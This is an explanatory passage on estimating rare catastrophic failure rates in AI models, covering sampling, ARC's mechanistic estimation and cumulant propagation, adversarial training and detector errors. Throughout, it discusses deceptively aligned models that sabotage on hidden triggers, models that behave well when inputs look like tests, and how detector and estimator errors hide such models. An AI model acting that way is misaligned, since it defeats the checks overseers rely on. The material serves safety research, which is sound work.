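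Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed answers with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was a favourable test, because they split the rewordings at random and nearly every request in the larger set had a paraphrase in the smaller one.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and did not study distribution shift. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from 1,000 queries to the assistant's billion would require an extrapolation of six.

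The assumption matters because the ten highest scores reflect only the kinds of query in the test. Suppose one query in a million includes a trigger on which the model always fails. A test of 1,000 queries will miss it 99.9% of the time, and the line will then reflect only queries without the trigger. In the example above, the forecast for the worst of a million queries would still be 6.5%, although the true value is more likely than not to be 100%. The forecasts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* were too low for this reason.

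Drawing the test queries from a wider distribution helps only if the trigger becomes common enough to appear among them. The forecast failure rate is then for the wider distribution, so developers still need the density-ratio bound to turn it into a limit on the failure rate in deployment.

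## Estimating the failure rate when no failing input can be found

Importance sampling needs some observed failures, and extreme-value forecasts need test queries that come at least close to failing. Sampling from a very wide distribution may produce neither. If developers randomise ten details of a document to imitate the situation that would trigger a model's failure, a convincing document might turn up once in $10^{30}$ draws, and nothing would guide a search towards one. The failure rate is still a definite number, fixed by the distribution, the model and the detector. ARC wants to deduce it from the model's weights without ever producing a failing input, and calls the result a *mechanistic estimate*.

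The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the simplest example. Suppose a catastrophe detector flags an output only when three independent conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. The failure rate is then $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Counting failures would take about $10^{18}$ draws, but measuring how often each condition holds takes only about three million. That is a bare minimum, because if every draw checks all three conditions, each should appear about three times, and there is a 14% chance that at least one never appears. Thirty million draws would give the product to within about a third. This method estimates the failure rate without finding a failing input or showing what one looks like.

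The estimate is only as good as the evidence that the three conditions are independent and that failure requires all of them. If the conditions always occurred together, measuring each one separately would give the same three probabilities, but the failure rate would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher than their product. ARC wants the evidence to come from the internals of the model and the detector. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, so ARC does not expect people to read it and would write it in a formal language for an algorithm to use.

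### Modelling the activations layer by layer

Real networks don't have labelled conditions, so Xu's 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center sketches a more general procedure. It treats the model and the detector as one large network that outputs 1 on failing inputs and 0 on all others. The procedure starts from a formula for the input distribution and approximates the distribution of activations it produces in the first layer. It uses the result to approximate the distribution in the second layer, and so on through the last layer. The estimated failure rate is the probability that the final distribution gives to the output 1.

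The approximations have to be simple enough to compute with. An obvious choice is the multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, which needs only an average for each neuron and a covariance for each pair. At every layer, the procedure replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian with the same averages and covariances, which is also the closest Gaussian in KL divergence.

Approximating a single neuron's output with a Gaussian can cause large errors. Many networks pass each neuron's value $z$ through a function called ReLU, which outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ follows a standard Gaussian, the output has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A Gaussian with the same average and standard deviation gives a 25% probability to negative outputs, which ReLU never produces. It also gives outputs above 3 a probability of $4 \times 10^{-6}$, when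 the true probability is 0.00135. That estimate is about 320 times too low, in the region that matters for rare failures. The approximation improves as layers get wider, because a neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and sums of many small, nearly independent terms are close to Gaussian.

Xu also considers describing each layer as a sum of independent features, as sparse autoencoders do in interpretability research. An ordinary autoencoder learns its features from samples, so it is unlikely to learn one that matters only for catastrophes. Xu's version would calculate its training loss from the previous layer's features, so it could in principle respond to events that no sample contains. But that loss is a KL divergence, which averages over typical inputs. A "lethality" feature might be the best predictor of a catastrophe and still barely affect the average. Xu leaves finding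 a better loss as an open problem. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, also relies on independence, though only in one layer.

### Two flaws in the layer-by-layer picture

ARC believes this framework is fundamentally flawed, even with better approximations. ARC researcher Thomas Read gave a counterexample. Let $h$ be a scrambling function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs, with no usable pattern. The first layer of a network receives $x$ and passes on both $x$ and $h(x)$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two values of $h(x)$ match. They always do, so the network outputs 1 on every input.

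The procedure cannot track how $h(x)$ depends on $x$. After the first layer, it records a typical $x$ and, separately, a fair coin flip for $h(x)$. When the second layer recalculates $h(x)$, the procedure treats the result as another independent fair coin flip. Two such flips match half the time, so it estimates 0.5 when the true probability is 1.

The error compounds with more layers. If a catastrophe required forty such matches, the procedure would multiply forty factors of $1/2$ and report a failure rate of about $10^{-12}$. That meets the engineering assistant's target of $10^{-11}$, even though the model fails every time. An estimator can avoid this error if it accounts for the fact that the two layers perform the same calculation and treats $h(x)$ as one coin flip. To do this, it must model the activations of the whole network together, because a layer-by-layer summary discards the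 information about how each value arose.

Modelling the whole network together brings its own difficulty, which Eric Neyman, also at ARC, illustrated with a random function $f$ on $N$ possible inputs. With probability one half, $f$ outputs 0 on every input. Otherwise it outputs 1 on a single hidden input. The true failure rate is either 0 or $1/N$, but nobody can tell which in a reasonable time, so a reasonable estimate is $1/(2N)$. For inputs of 100 bits, this is about $4 \times 10^{-31}$.

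No probability distribution over a network's activations gives a usable estimate of the failure rate when no failing input can be found. If the distribution contains only activations that some input could produce, it is equivalent to a distribution over inputs. Its estimate is then positive only if it includes the failing input, which nobody can find, so the estimate will nearly always be zero. If the distribution also contains impossible activations, the estimate is unreliable for networks that check their own work. Those checks always pass on real inputs, but under the distribution they would sometimes fail, and the network could then do anything.

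Xu concludes that the estimate shouldn't come from a distribution over activations, but could come from summary quantities such as averages and correlations. There might be no distribution that has all of these values, but this isn't a problem as long as nobody knows of a specific contradiction.

### Why the estimates cannot be exact

Neyman's function is one example of a general difficulty. Calculating exactly how often a network fails is at least NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve every problem in NP quickly. One such problem, 3-SAT, asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a particular value. A network could fail on exactly the inputs that satisfy some 3-SAT formula, and its failure rate would then be the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula.

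In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted one belief about how hard this is, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof. The refutation does not settle P versus NP, the question of whether NP-hard problems have fast solutions, and it does not help much with large networks. Translating a network into 3-SAT takes roughly one variable for each elementary operation it performs, so an algorithm that is faster than exponential in the number of variables may still take longer than trying every input. Counting the failing inputs is also harder than deciding whether one exists.

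A count that is hard to compute exactly can still be estimated well. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time, so if the clauses were independent, a formula with $C$ clauses would be true with probability $(7/8)^C$. For Xu's example, which has three clauses and five variables, this estimate is 67%. Checking all 32 assignments gives 62.5%. For a random formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, the estimate is $4 \times 10^{-18}$ and takes a few seconds to calculate.

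If each clause is random, $(7/8)^C$ is exactly the average over all possible formulas, but it may be badly wrong for a formula that someone has chosen. For instance, one variable might appear in 20 clauses, always in the form that makes the clause true when the variable is true. Half of all assignments then satisfy all 20, so the formula's probability of being true is about seven times the simple estimate. An estimator that knows about the variable can correct for it. A trained model is like a chosen formula, but far larger. Treating its weights as random would, in Xu's words, "produce a terrible estimate" of how often it behaves catastrophically.

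### The matching sampling principle

If exact answers are impossible, ARC needs another standard for when an estimate is good enough. In 2025 it chose random sampling as that standard and named its conjecture that the standard can be met the *matching sampling principle*. According to this conjecture, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the particular network, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

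To state this exactly, let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context that selects which question to ask. Let $\pi$ be an explanation no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor, and let $\varepsilon$ set the precision, so that the estimator competes with $1/\varepsilon^2$ random draws. The principle states that there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ such that every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ for which, at every $\varepsilon$, the estimator is mechanistic, takes no more time than $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network (again up to a constant) and satisfies

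$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\leq\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling. Because the context $c$ is random, the explanation has to describe the network well enough to answer many questions. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

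"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but Winer's 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, in the whole network or in any part of it. Suppose a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer $100/2^n$, because it updates only the 100 inputs it checked and keeps the prediction of 0 for the rest. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this must exist, and the estimator should not answer 1 until it has that explanation.

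The principle rests on the idea that large surprises have causes. Suppose a simple analysis of a circuit predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Ten thousand random draws would reveal the gap, so a mechanistic method has to account for it too. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes them correlated, and an explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first ten input bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then lists the ten bits, and the estimator tries every combination. ARC has not proved that every such gap can be explained, but it has a growing list of cases where it can and no convincing counterexample.

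The principle alone guarantees nothing about rare failures. If the failure rate is $p$, sampling with $N$ draws has an expected squared error of about $p/N$. Always answering zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $1/N$. For a rate of $10^{-18}$ and a million draws, answering zero has a squared error a trillion times smaller than sampling's, but gives no information about safety. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on even the most awkward networks will do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, as in the example with three conditions. The principle doesn't imply this, so it needs experimental evidence.

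### Results for wide random networks

ARC's early successes were on problems similar to the three conditions. One was to estimate the probability that a random vector makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with each of $k$ other random vectors. Each condition holds half the time, so with 30 vectors the answer is about $10^{-9}$, but the conditions are slightly correlated, so multiplying the individual probabilities is not accurate enough. ARC's algorithm adds one vector at a time and approximates the combined condition with a polynomial, whose average it can compute exactly. According to *Competing with sampling*, this matches sampling, and the same approach works for random formulas like those in 3-SAT.

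Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) published the first results for neural networks with many layers in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a function such as ReLU. The researchers drew the weights at random, as developers do before training, and estimated each network's average output over random Gaussian inputs without running any input through it.

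Their method, *cumulant propagation*, extends the Gaussian approximation. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order $K$ from layer to layer. The effect of multiplying by a weight matrix is easy to calculate exactly. For the ReLU step, the algorithm approximates the ReLU with polynomials and drops the smallest terms. The tracked quantities needn't belong to any real distribution, which is the kind of summary Xu had called for in the post.

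The researchers proved that, for networks of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers, the new method reaches a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the new method is faster by a factor of $n$. The proof assumes an error tolerance that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ and polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU.

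The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with about 17 billion random draws per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient in most comparisons and sometimes more. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The operation counts somewhat overstate the method's practical advantage because the code often takes longer to run than sampling does, which the researchers attribute to a lack of optimisation.

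To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 only when its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often the output was 1 in 205 random networks of width 256. The algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random draws. With that many draws, sampling is nearly useless for probabilities below about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. At probabilities 100 times lower than this, the algorithm's relative error was still under 30%. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

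This is good evidence that a mechanistic method can estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. It also partly answers Matolcsi's objection, fair at the time, that ARC had only a simple method that performed worse than importance sampling and a theorem about a toy problem. But the event is a very easy case, in which a single value, the sum of 256 others, lands far out on a smooth and nearly Gaussian tail. It involves no trigger, no self-checking and nothing that anyone optimised. The smallest probability estimated is also about 2,000 times the engineering assistant's target.

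### Depth, and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth is the main weakness of cumulant propagation because each layer's approximation feeds into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, in units where $N$ random draws have an error of $1/N$. In June 2026 ARC launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to estimate the average outputs of random networks from their weights, within a fixed amount of arithmetic (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). In both main phases the limit was enough to run each network roughly 65,000 times. Entrants could use any method, including sampling.

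The organisers changed the size of the networks as they went. Leaving out the unknown constant, the conjecture gives a third-order method ($K=3$) the following accuracy:

| Networks | Hidden layers | Width | $(L/n)^3$ | Random draws with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up round | 8 | 256 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 33,000 |
| Phase 1 | 32 | 256 | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 500 |
| Phase 2 | 16 | 1,024 | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 260,000 |

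Because the constant is unknown, the last column is useful only for comparing the rows, but the results followed the same pattern. In the warm-up round, the organisers had the impression that the leading entries combined ARC's third-order algorithm with small learned networks. In Phase 1, where the networks were four times as deep, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 so that cumulant-based methods could compete again.

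Phase 2 accepted entries until 17 October 2026 and offered $100,000 in prizes. In *Everything we tried*, the entrant 504aldo published a third-order cumulant method and 25 ideas that had failed. The method ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard while using a quarter of the allowed arithmetic, and 504aldo did not expect to catch the leaders.

The organisers had said on the contest's AIcrowd page that they expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. Phase 1 doesn't refute this, because the matching sampling principle concerns the best estimator that exists, not the best that people can find in six weeks. But 32 layers is not especially deep, and these were random networks, which ARC regards as the easy case. Nobody knows of a mechanistic method that matches sampling for networks whose depth grows with their width.

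### What is missing for trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the whole project to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator for random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step would be to update the estimator after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Cumulant propagation works on a random network because the activations are close to Gaussian and the largest deviations are those of the lowest orders. Training can make a particular high-order deviation decisive. For example, a neuron might fire only when five specific features coincide, and a catastrophe might well depend on such a coincidence. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track all of them, so ARC wants to give the estimator "advice" that picks out the ones that matter, and to revise the advice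 as training proceeds. One form of advice would be a more structured distribution over weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it. ARC doubts that this works as stated, for instance when a model first applies a scrambling function to its own weights.

*Competing with sampling* describes the furthest step so far in this direction, which concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. The advice for these networks is a set of large tables of numbers that describe the trained function, and ARC believes it can compile them during training. In late 2025, ARC was still working out how to combine the tables efficiently. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

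Watching the training seems necessary as well as convenient. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If training produced weights like that, studying the finished model would be hopeless, and only a record of how its structure developed would help. The method then couldn't be applied later to a model whose training nobody had followed. ARC's version of the principle for trained networks also allows the search for an explanation to take as long as training, which could double the total computation. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, though a company racing its competitors may disagree.

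### Knowing what the model knows

Even if all of this works and developers have a perfect account of the model's computation, Matolcsi's objection in *Low Probability Estimation* still applies. In his example of three rare properties, the failure rate is $8 \times 10^{-12}$ if they are independent in real prompts and up to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ if they coincide, and developers cannot tell from the weights which is the case. The sample hardly narrows this range. If the true rate were $10^{-5}$, over a million times the independent estimate, about 90% of samples that size would contain no prompt with all three properties.

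According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that developers don't need the true probability. If the model has learned the correlation, the weights represent it somewhere and the explanation should reveal it. If it hasn't, the developers don't need to know about it either. This makes sense when the concern is a model that fails on purpose. A deceptively aligned assistant that plans to act on some signal must have a reason to think the signal will come, and an estimate that uses the same information should reflect the danger.

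Xu gives a supporting argument by analogy with training. Training uses a known amount of computation to produce the model, including its harmful plans. So there should be a parallel process, using about the same amount of computation, that starts with an estimate for random weights and updates it with each piece of information that training builds into the model. The final estimate would reflect everything that went into the model. ARC is still trying to establish that this second process exists.

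Matolcsi calls ARC's position reasonable, but thinks it gives up more than ARC admits. A chatbot that turns hostile on certain odd prompts contains no information about how often it will receive them. An estimate based only on the information in the model is therefore of little use for finding the real rate of accidental failures like this, which matters if the chatbot runs critical infrastructure.

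For deliberate failures, Matolcsi asks what "knows" means. ARC sometimes speaks of what the training algorithm knows, and he writes that after a year there he still couldn't explain the idea. In the plainer sense, a scheming model knows something because it assigns some probability to its signal appearing while it makes its plans. The signal might be the prime factors of a published number that nobody can yet factor. Extracting that probability would be valuable, but he sees it as no different from extracting any other belief that a model would rather hide, a problem ARC had worked on for years under the name *eliciting latent knowledge*. Since the belief is present at the one moment when the model makes its plan, pushing a distribution of inputs through the layers seems an odd way to look for it.

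He also doubts that such estimates are achievable at all. For example, he thinks nobody could work out how likely ChatGPT is to answer a prompt of ten random dictionary words with a reply of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you", because a story could drift there in too many ways to add up. Sampling methods might work better in this case than he allows, since developers can train a copy of the model to end on that sentence and reweight the results. His doubt is more convincing for failures that no one can describe in advance, which are the ones that mechanistic estimation is for.

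Winer has more recently answered that developers may sample the world as long as they analyse the model mechanistically. This deals with the correlation only when prompts with several of the properties are common enough to appear in the sample, or when developers already know what form the correlation takes. On the narrower question of deliberate failure, the disagreement is about whether a search for structure that follows training would detect a plan whose trigger has never fired. Experiments on random networks can't answer that, because those networks contain no plans.

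### Christiano's odds

In August 2026 Christiano divided ARC's programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation good enough to predict it. He thinks this is very likely, and points out that mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain such regularities. The second is that finding the explanation takes little more effort than finding the behaviour did. People could explain by hand the mathematical patterns they discovered by hand, so perhaps gradient descent can explain what it finds. He gives the second bet a less than 50% chance of being right.

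He gives ARC a 10% chance of reaching all of its most ambitious goals, which are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the chance of failure, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce that risk by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months, which would be by August 2027 at the latest.

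## Using the estimate as a bound or as a training signal

Developers can use an estimated failure rate as a bound or as a training signal. In the first case, they put it into the density-ratio inequality to help decide whether the engineering assistant is safe enough to release. In the second, they change the model until the estimate falls. An error that makes the estimate useless for one purpose can be harmless for the other.

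Suppose an estimator always returns a thousandth of the true rate. With $\kappa$ at 100, the assistant needs an evaluation failure rate of at most $10^{-13}$, and the estimator returns exactly $10^{-13}$. The true rate is then $10^{-10}$, so the deployment rate could be as high as $10^{-8}$, and a billion requests could bring ten catastrophes. The same estimator works perfectly as a training signal, because the estimate halves whenever the true rate halves. An estimator that returned 1 for every model would never understate the risk, but it would be useless for training because its output would not change as the model improved.

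A bound therefore needs an estimate whose largest possible error developers know, and a $\kappa$ they can defend, whereas a training signal only has to fall when the model becomes safer and not otherwise. Angell and colleagues produce risk figures for models that answer billions of queries a day. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, uses measured failures as training signals. Its AI agents devised training methods and data that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Those failures are common enough for public benchmarks to measure, so the signal is far easier to obtain than the assistant's.

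The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a "best guess" rather than a mathematical bound. In the discussion under its 2024 post on tail risk, a commenter asked about certified robustness, which proves limits on how a network can behave. One of its techniques, interval propagation, gives each neuron a range of possible values and works out the widest range that could result in the next layer. If a neuron adds up 100 independent values of $+1$ or $-1$, the total nearly always lies within 30 of zero, but the interval runs from $-100$ to $100$. The excess compounds from layer to layer until the range permits almost any output, and ARC replied that it prefers a best guess for this reason. But a best guess can be too low, so developers who want a bound have to add a margin. If they have good evidence that the estimator is never more than 1,000 times too low, they need an estimate of $10^{-16}$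 to support a bound of $10^{-13}$.

### The training loop

The Alignment Research Center describes a training scheme with two optimisers that work against each other. One adjusts the input distribution $D$ to raise the failure rate, and the other adjusts the model $M$ to lower it:

$$\min_M \max_D \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

Both optimisers work with an estimate of this probability. Training must also reward useful answers, since an assistant that refuses every request never fails.

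A search over distributions can succeed where a search for a failing input would not. Suppose an assistant fails only when three randomised details, each with 1,000 possible values, are all right. A search that tries complete documents gets no useful feedback until it hits the one failing combination in a billion. A search over distributions starts with all three details random and an estimate of $10^{-9}$. Fixing the first detail at its right value raises the estimate to $10^{-6}$, fixing the second raises it to $10^{-3}$, and fixing the third raises it to 1. The search needs at most 3,000 estimates because it can find the right value of each detail separately.

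This works only if the estimator can distinguish $10^{-6}$ from zero. With plain sampling, that takes about three million runs for each of the 1,000 values of the first detail, or three billion in all, so the search would take more computation than brute force. The search saves computation only if the estimator is more efficient than plain sampling.

Xu gives a simple version in which the adversary chooses the means and covariances of a normal distribution over inputs. If the adversary instead chose a finite list of inputs, the failure rate would be positive only when the list included a failing input, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton describes using the estimate to select models that don't cause the catastrophe. Christiano's broader plan in *Returning to ARC* is to predict from a mechanistic explanation how a model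 will generalise, and to build a better loss function from those predictions.

A very small estimate needs rescaling before a model can learn from it. If developers add the failure rate itself to the training loss, a rate of $10^{-12}$ changes the loss by at most $10^{-12}$, which is far smaller than the ordinary variation between batches. They can instead add its natural logarithm, which falls by 2.3 with every tenfold improvement, however small the rate. But then an estimator whose error varies by a factor of ten adds noise as large as the change from a tenfold improvement.

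The final estimate from such a loop does not yet bound the failure rate in deployment, because the adversary has been moving $D$ towards failures and may have left out ordinary requests altogether, which would make $\kappa$ infinite. To get a bound, developers need to either return to a wide distribution and estimate the failure rate there, or show that the rate is low on every distribution in a large family. If deployment is within a factor $\kappa$ of at least one member of that family, its failure rate is at most $\kappa$ times the highest rate in the family, even if the developers don't know which member that is. However, an adversary may fail to find a distribution with a high failure rate even when the family contains one.

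### Searching for descriptions of situations

Christiano's relaxed adversarial training is an older form of this idea. Its adversary looks for a description of a situation in which the model would fail. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this description a *pseudo-input*. An adversary can't write an input that contains the prime factors of a number nobody can yet factor, but it can easily write the description "an input that contains the factors".

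Christiano sets two conditions on pseudo-inputs. It must be easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any of them, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. The first condition rules out descriptions that already assume the model fails, such as a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone, because no model could pass such a test. ARC's loop needs a similar restriction, or the adversary could choose "the inputs on which this model fails".

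Hubinger's post replaces the restriction with a weighting. It scores each description $\alpha$ by how likely deployment inputs are to fit it, times how likely the model is to fail on those that do. The penalty on the model is the highest score:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \Pr_{x \sim P}[\alpha(x)] \cdot \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \in F \mid \alpha(x)].$$

A description that no real input will fit gets a score near zero, so the model's penalty for failing on it is small. But if the factors have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of appearing in a request, and the model always fails when they do, the score is $10^{-8}$, a thousand times the assistant's target.

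Each product is the probability that a deployment input both fits the description and causes a failure, so it can be lower than the true failure rate but never higher. If the failures fall into ten equally likely kinds and every description covers only one, the highest product is a tenth of the true rate. The description "any input" would give the full rate, but evaluating it means estimating the true failure rate directly, which is the original problem.

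With this weighting, the training penalty is close to a bound, so it has similar requirements. Whoever scores the descriptions must be well calibrated about deployment. Hubinger proposes using an amplified version of the model as the scorer, with humans involved at least at first. He warns that learning more about how deployment differs from training could help a model choose when to misbehave. He thinks the scorer can be quite uncertain about most descriptions, within limits. For instance, if it can never put the chance of failure below 1%, only descriptions with a probability under $10^{-9}$ can meet the target of $10^{-11}$. The scorer must also judge how the model would behave on inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger hopes it can do this because a model can act only on signals it knows about, and an amplified version of the model should know about them too.

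### What the detector misses and what it flags

Developers can also use the estimate to find out whether a model is deceptively aligned, in which case they compare it with the rate for a benign model rather than with a target. Write $s$ for the rate at which a model really does something catastrophic, $d$ for the detector's chance of catching it, and $f$ for the rate at which the detector raises false alarms. The rate that developers can estimate is

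$$f + d\,s.$$

For a benign model $s$ is practically zero, which leaves $f$. Suppose a deceptively aligned model slips once in $10^{12}$ inputs, and the detector catches every slip but also flags harmless outputs once in $10^9$. The estimated rate is then $1.001 \times 10^{-9}$ for the deceptive model and $1.000 \times 10^{-9}$ for the benign one. To tell them apart, developers would need an estimator with an error well under 0.1%, and they would have to know the false-alarm rate just as precisely. With sampling, the difference would be as large as the random variation only after about $10^{15}$ draws.

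These are the effects of each kind of detector error:

| Detector error | On the bound | On training | On spotting a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can never recognise some catastrophe | No estimate is low enough | Leaves that catastrophe in place, and may favour it | Hides a model that knows which catastrophe this is |
| Recognises each catastrophe only rarely | Divide the estimate by the lowest chance | Works if the chance is similar for all kinds | Works if $d\,s$ is well above $f$ |
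| Flags harmless outputs | Still valid, but too high | Penalises harmless outputs and drowns out real failures | Hides any slips that are much rarer than the false alarms |

A false alarm rate of $10^{-9}$ would make the bound useless for the assistant. With $\kappa$ at 100, the bound could never go below $10^{-7}$, or a hundred possible catastrophes in a billion requests. Training the model to avoid harmless outputs that look alarming may lower this minimum, though it would probably also make the model less useful.

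A detector that misses most catastrophes can still be better than one that catches them all, if it raises far fewer false alarms. If a stricter definition lowers $d$ from 100% to 1% and $f$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-16}$, the deceptive model's slips produce flags at a rate of $10^{-14}$, a hundred times the false-alarm rate. ARC took a similar view in reply to a commenter, who argued that training against the estimate would go wrong if the detector were not robust, just as training against a monitor would. ARC agreed that the detector had to be reasonably robust, but thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough.

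That works only if the chance of detection never drops to zero, and training tends to push it toward zero. Suppose the assistant produces two kinds of catastrophic plan, each at a rate of $10^{-9}$, and the detector catches half of one kind and a millionth of the other. If training removes only the kind that is easy to catch, the estimate falls by a factor of 500,000 while the true rate halves. If training turns the easy kind into the hard one, the estimate falls by a factor of about 250,000 and the true rate doesn't change.

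The Alignment Research Center would use a weaker, trusted AI as a detector. The detector has more time to think than the model it checks, can question that model about each part of a plan to look for inconsistencies, and can run its own experiments. It can also flag whatever it doesn't understand, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. The center accepts that harmless actions might fool the detector, as altered pictures fool image classifiers. If benign models produce such actions more often than deceptive models slip up, the comparison fails.

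The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use *mechanistic anomaly detection* for catastrophes that the detector cannot recognise. This would distinguish an output that is harmless from one that the model made to look harmless. If $A(x)$ is 1 when an output passes the detector for an unusual reason, training would minimise the average of $\max\{C(M(x)), A(x)\}$ instead of $C(M(x))$ alone. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now. ARC decided early on to work on estimation first, because it thought a good estimator was less likely to exist than a usable definition of catastrophe.

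### Failures on unrealistic inputs

Both optimisers will spend time on inputs that no user would send. The value of fixing the failures they find there depends on what causes them. If the assistant checks three signs of the year 2032 and sabotages a project when all three are present, a clumsy forged document may trigger the sabotage. Removing that behaviour from the model also removes the failure on real documents in 2032. If random tokens scramble the assistant's output and the detector happens to flag the result, fixing that will not make the assistant safer on coherent requests.

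These failures can also make the bound too loose. Suppose that half of the evaluation distribution is garbled text, on which the assistant fails once in a million inputs, and that garbled text makes up a billionth of real requests. The garbled half adds $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to the evaluation rate. With a $\kappa$ of 2 for the whole mixture, the developers could promise only a deployment rate below $10^{-6}$. Garbled text actually adds only about $10^{-15}$ to the deployment rate, provided that the garbled requests in deployment resemble those in the test. Developers should therefore give each part of a mixture its own ratio, as with the toxic-chemical requests, and allow for that ratio to rise sharply if somebody publishes a garbled string that makes the assistant fail.

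Developers can tell the useful cases from the useless ones in several ways. They can replace the odd parts of a failing input with plausible text, bit by bit, and see whether the model still fails. They can find which internal features drive the failure and check whether those features also respond to ordinary requests. The most direct test is to train the model only on unrealistic failures, then measure the rate on realistic inputs of a related failure that is common enough to count. If that rate doesn't change, training on the unrealistic failures is probably wasted effort.

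Training the model to lower the estimate may even do harm, because the model could learn to behave well whenever an input looks artificial. The estimate on those inputs would then fall because the model had become better at recognising tests. At Hilton's talk, an online listener asked why the rate on an ordinary distribution should represent the rate on an adversarial one. Hilton said he might not have a very good answer. He added that all adversarial training has this problem and depends on finding plausible situations.

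### Lowering the estimate without lowering the risk

Estimation errors matter more when the estimate is used as a training signal. One ARC reply listed how to know whether the estimates are reasonable, "especially when you train against them", as an open problem with best guesses.

A commenter gave an example of an error that training could exploit. A model that plans to misbehave when a certain number is factored might run several checks to avoid being fooled. Real factors pass all the checks together, so an estimator that treats the checks as independent makes the same kind of error as with Read's scrambling function. The commenter thought this pattern would be quite common because networks often combine many pieces of evidence for one fact.

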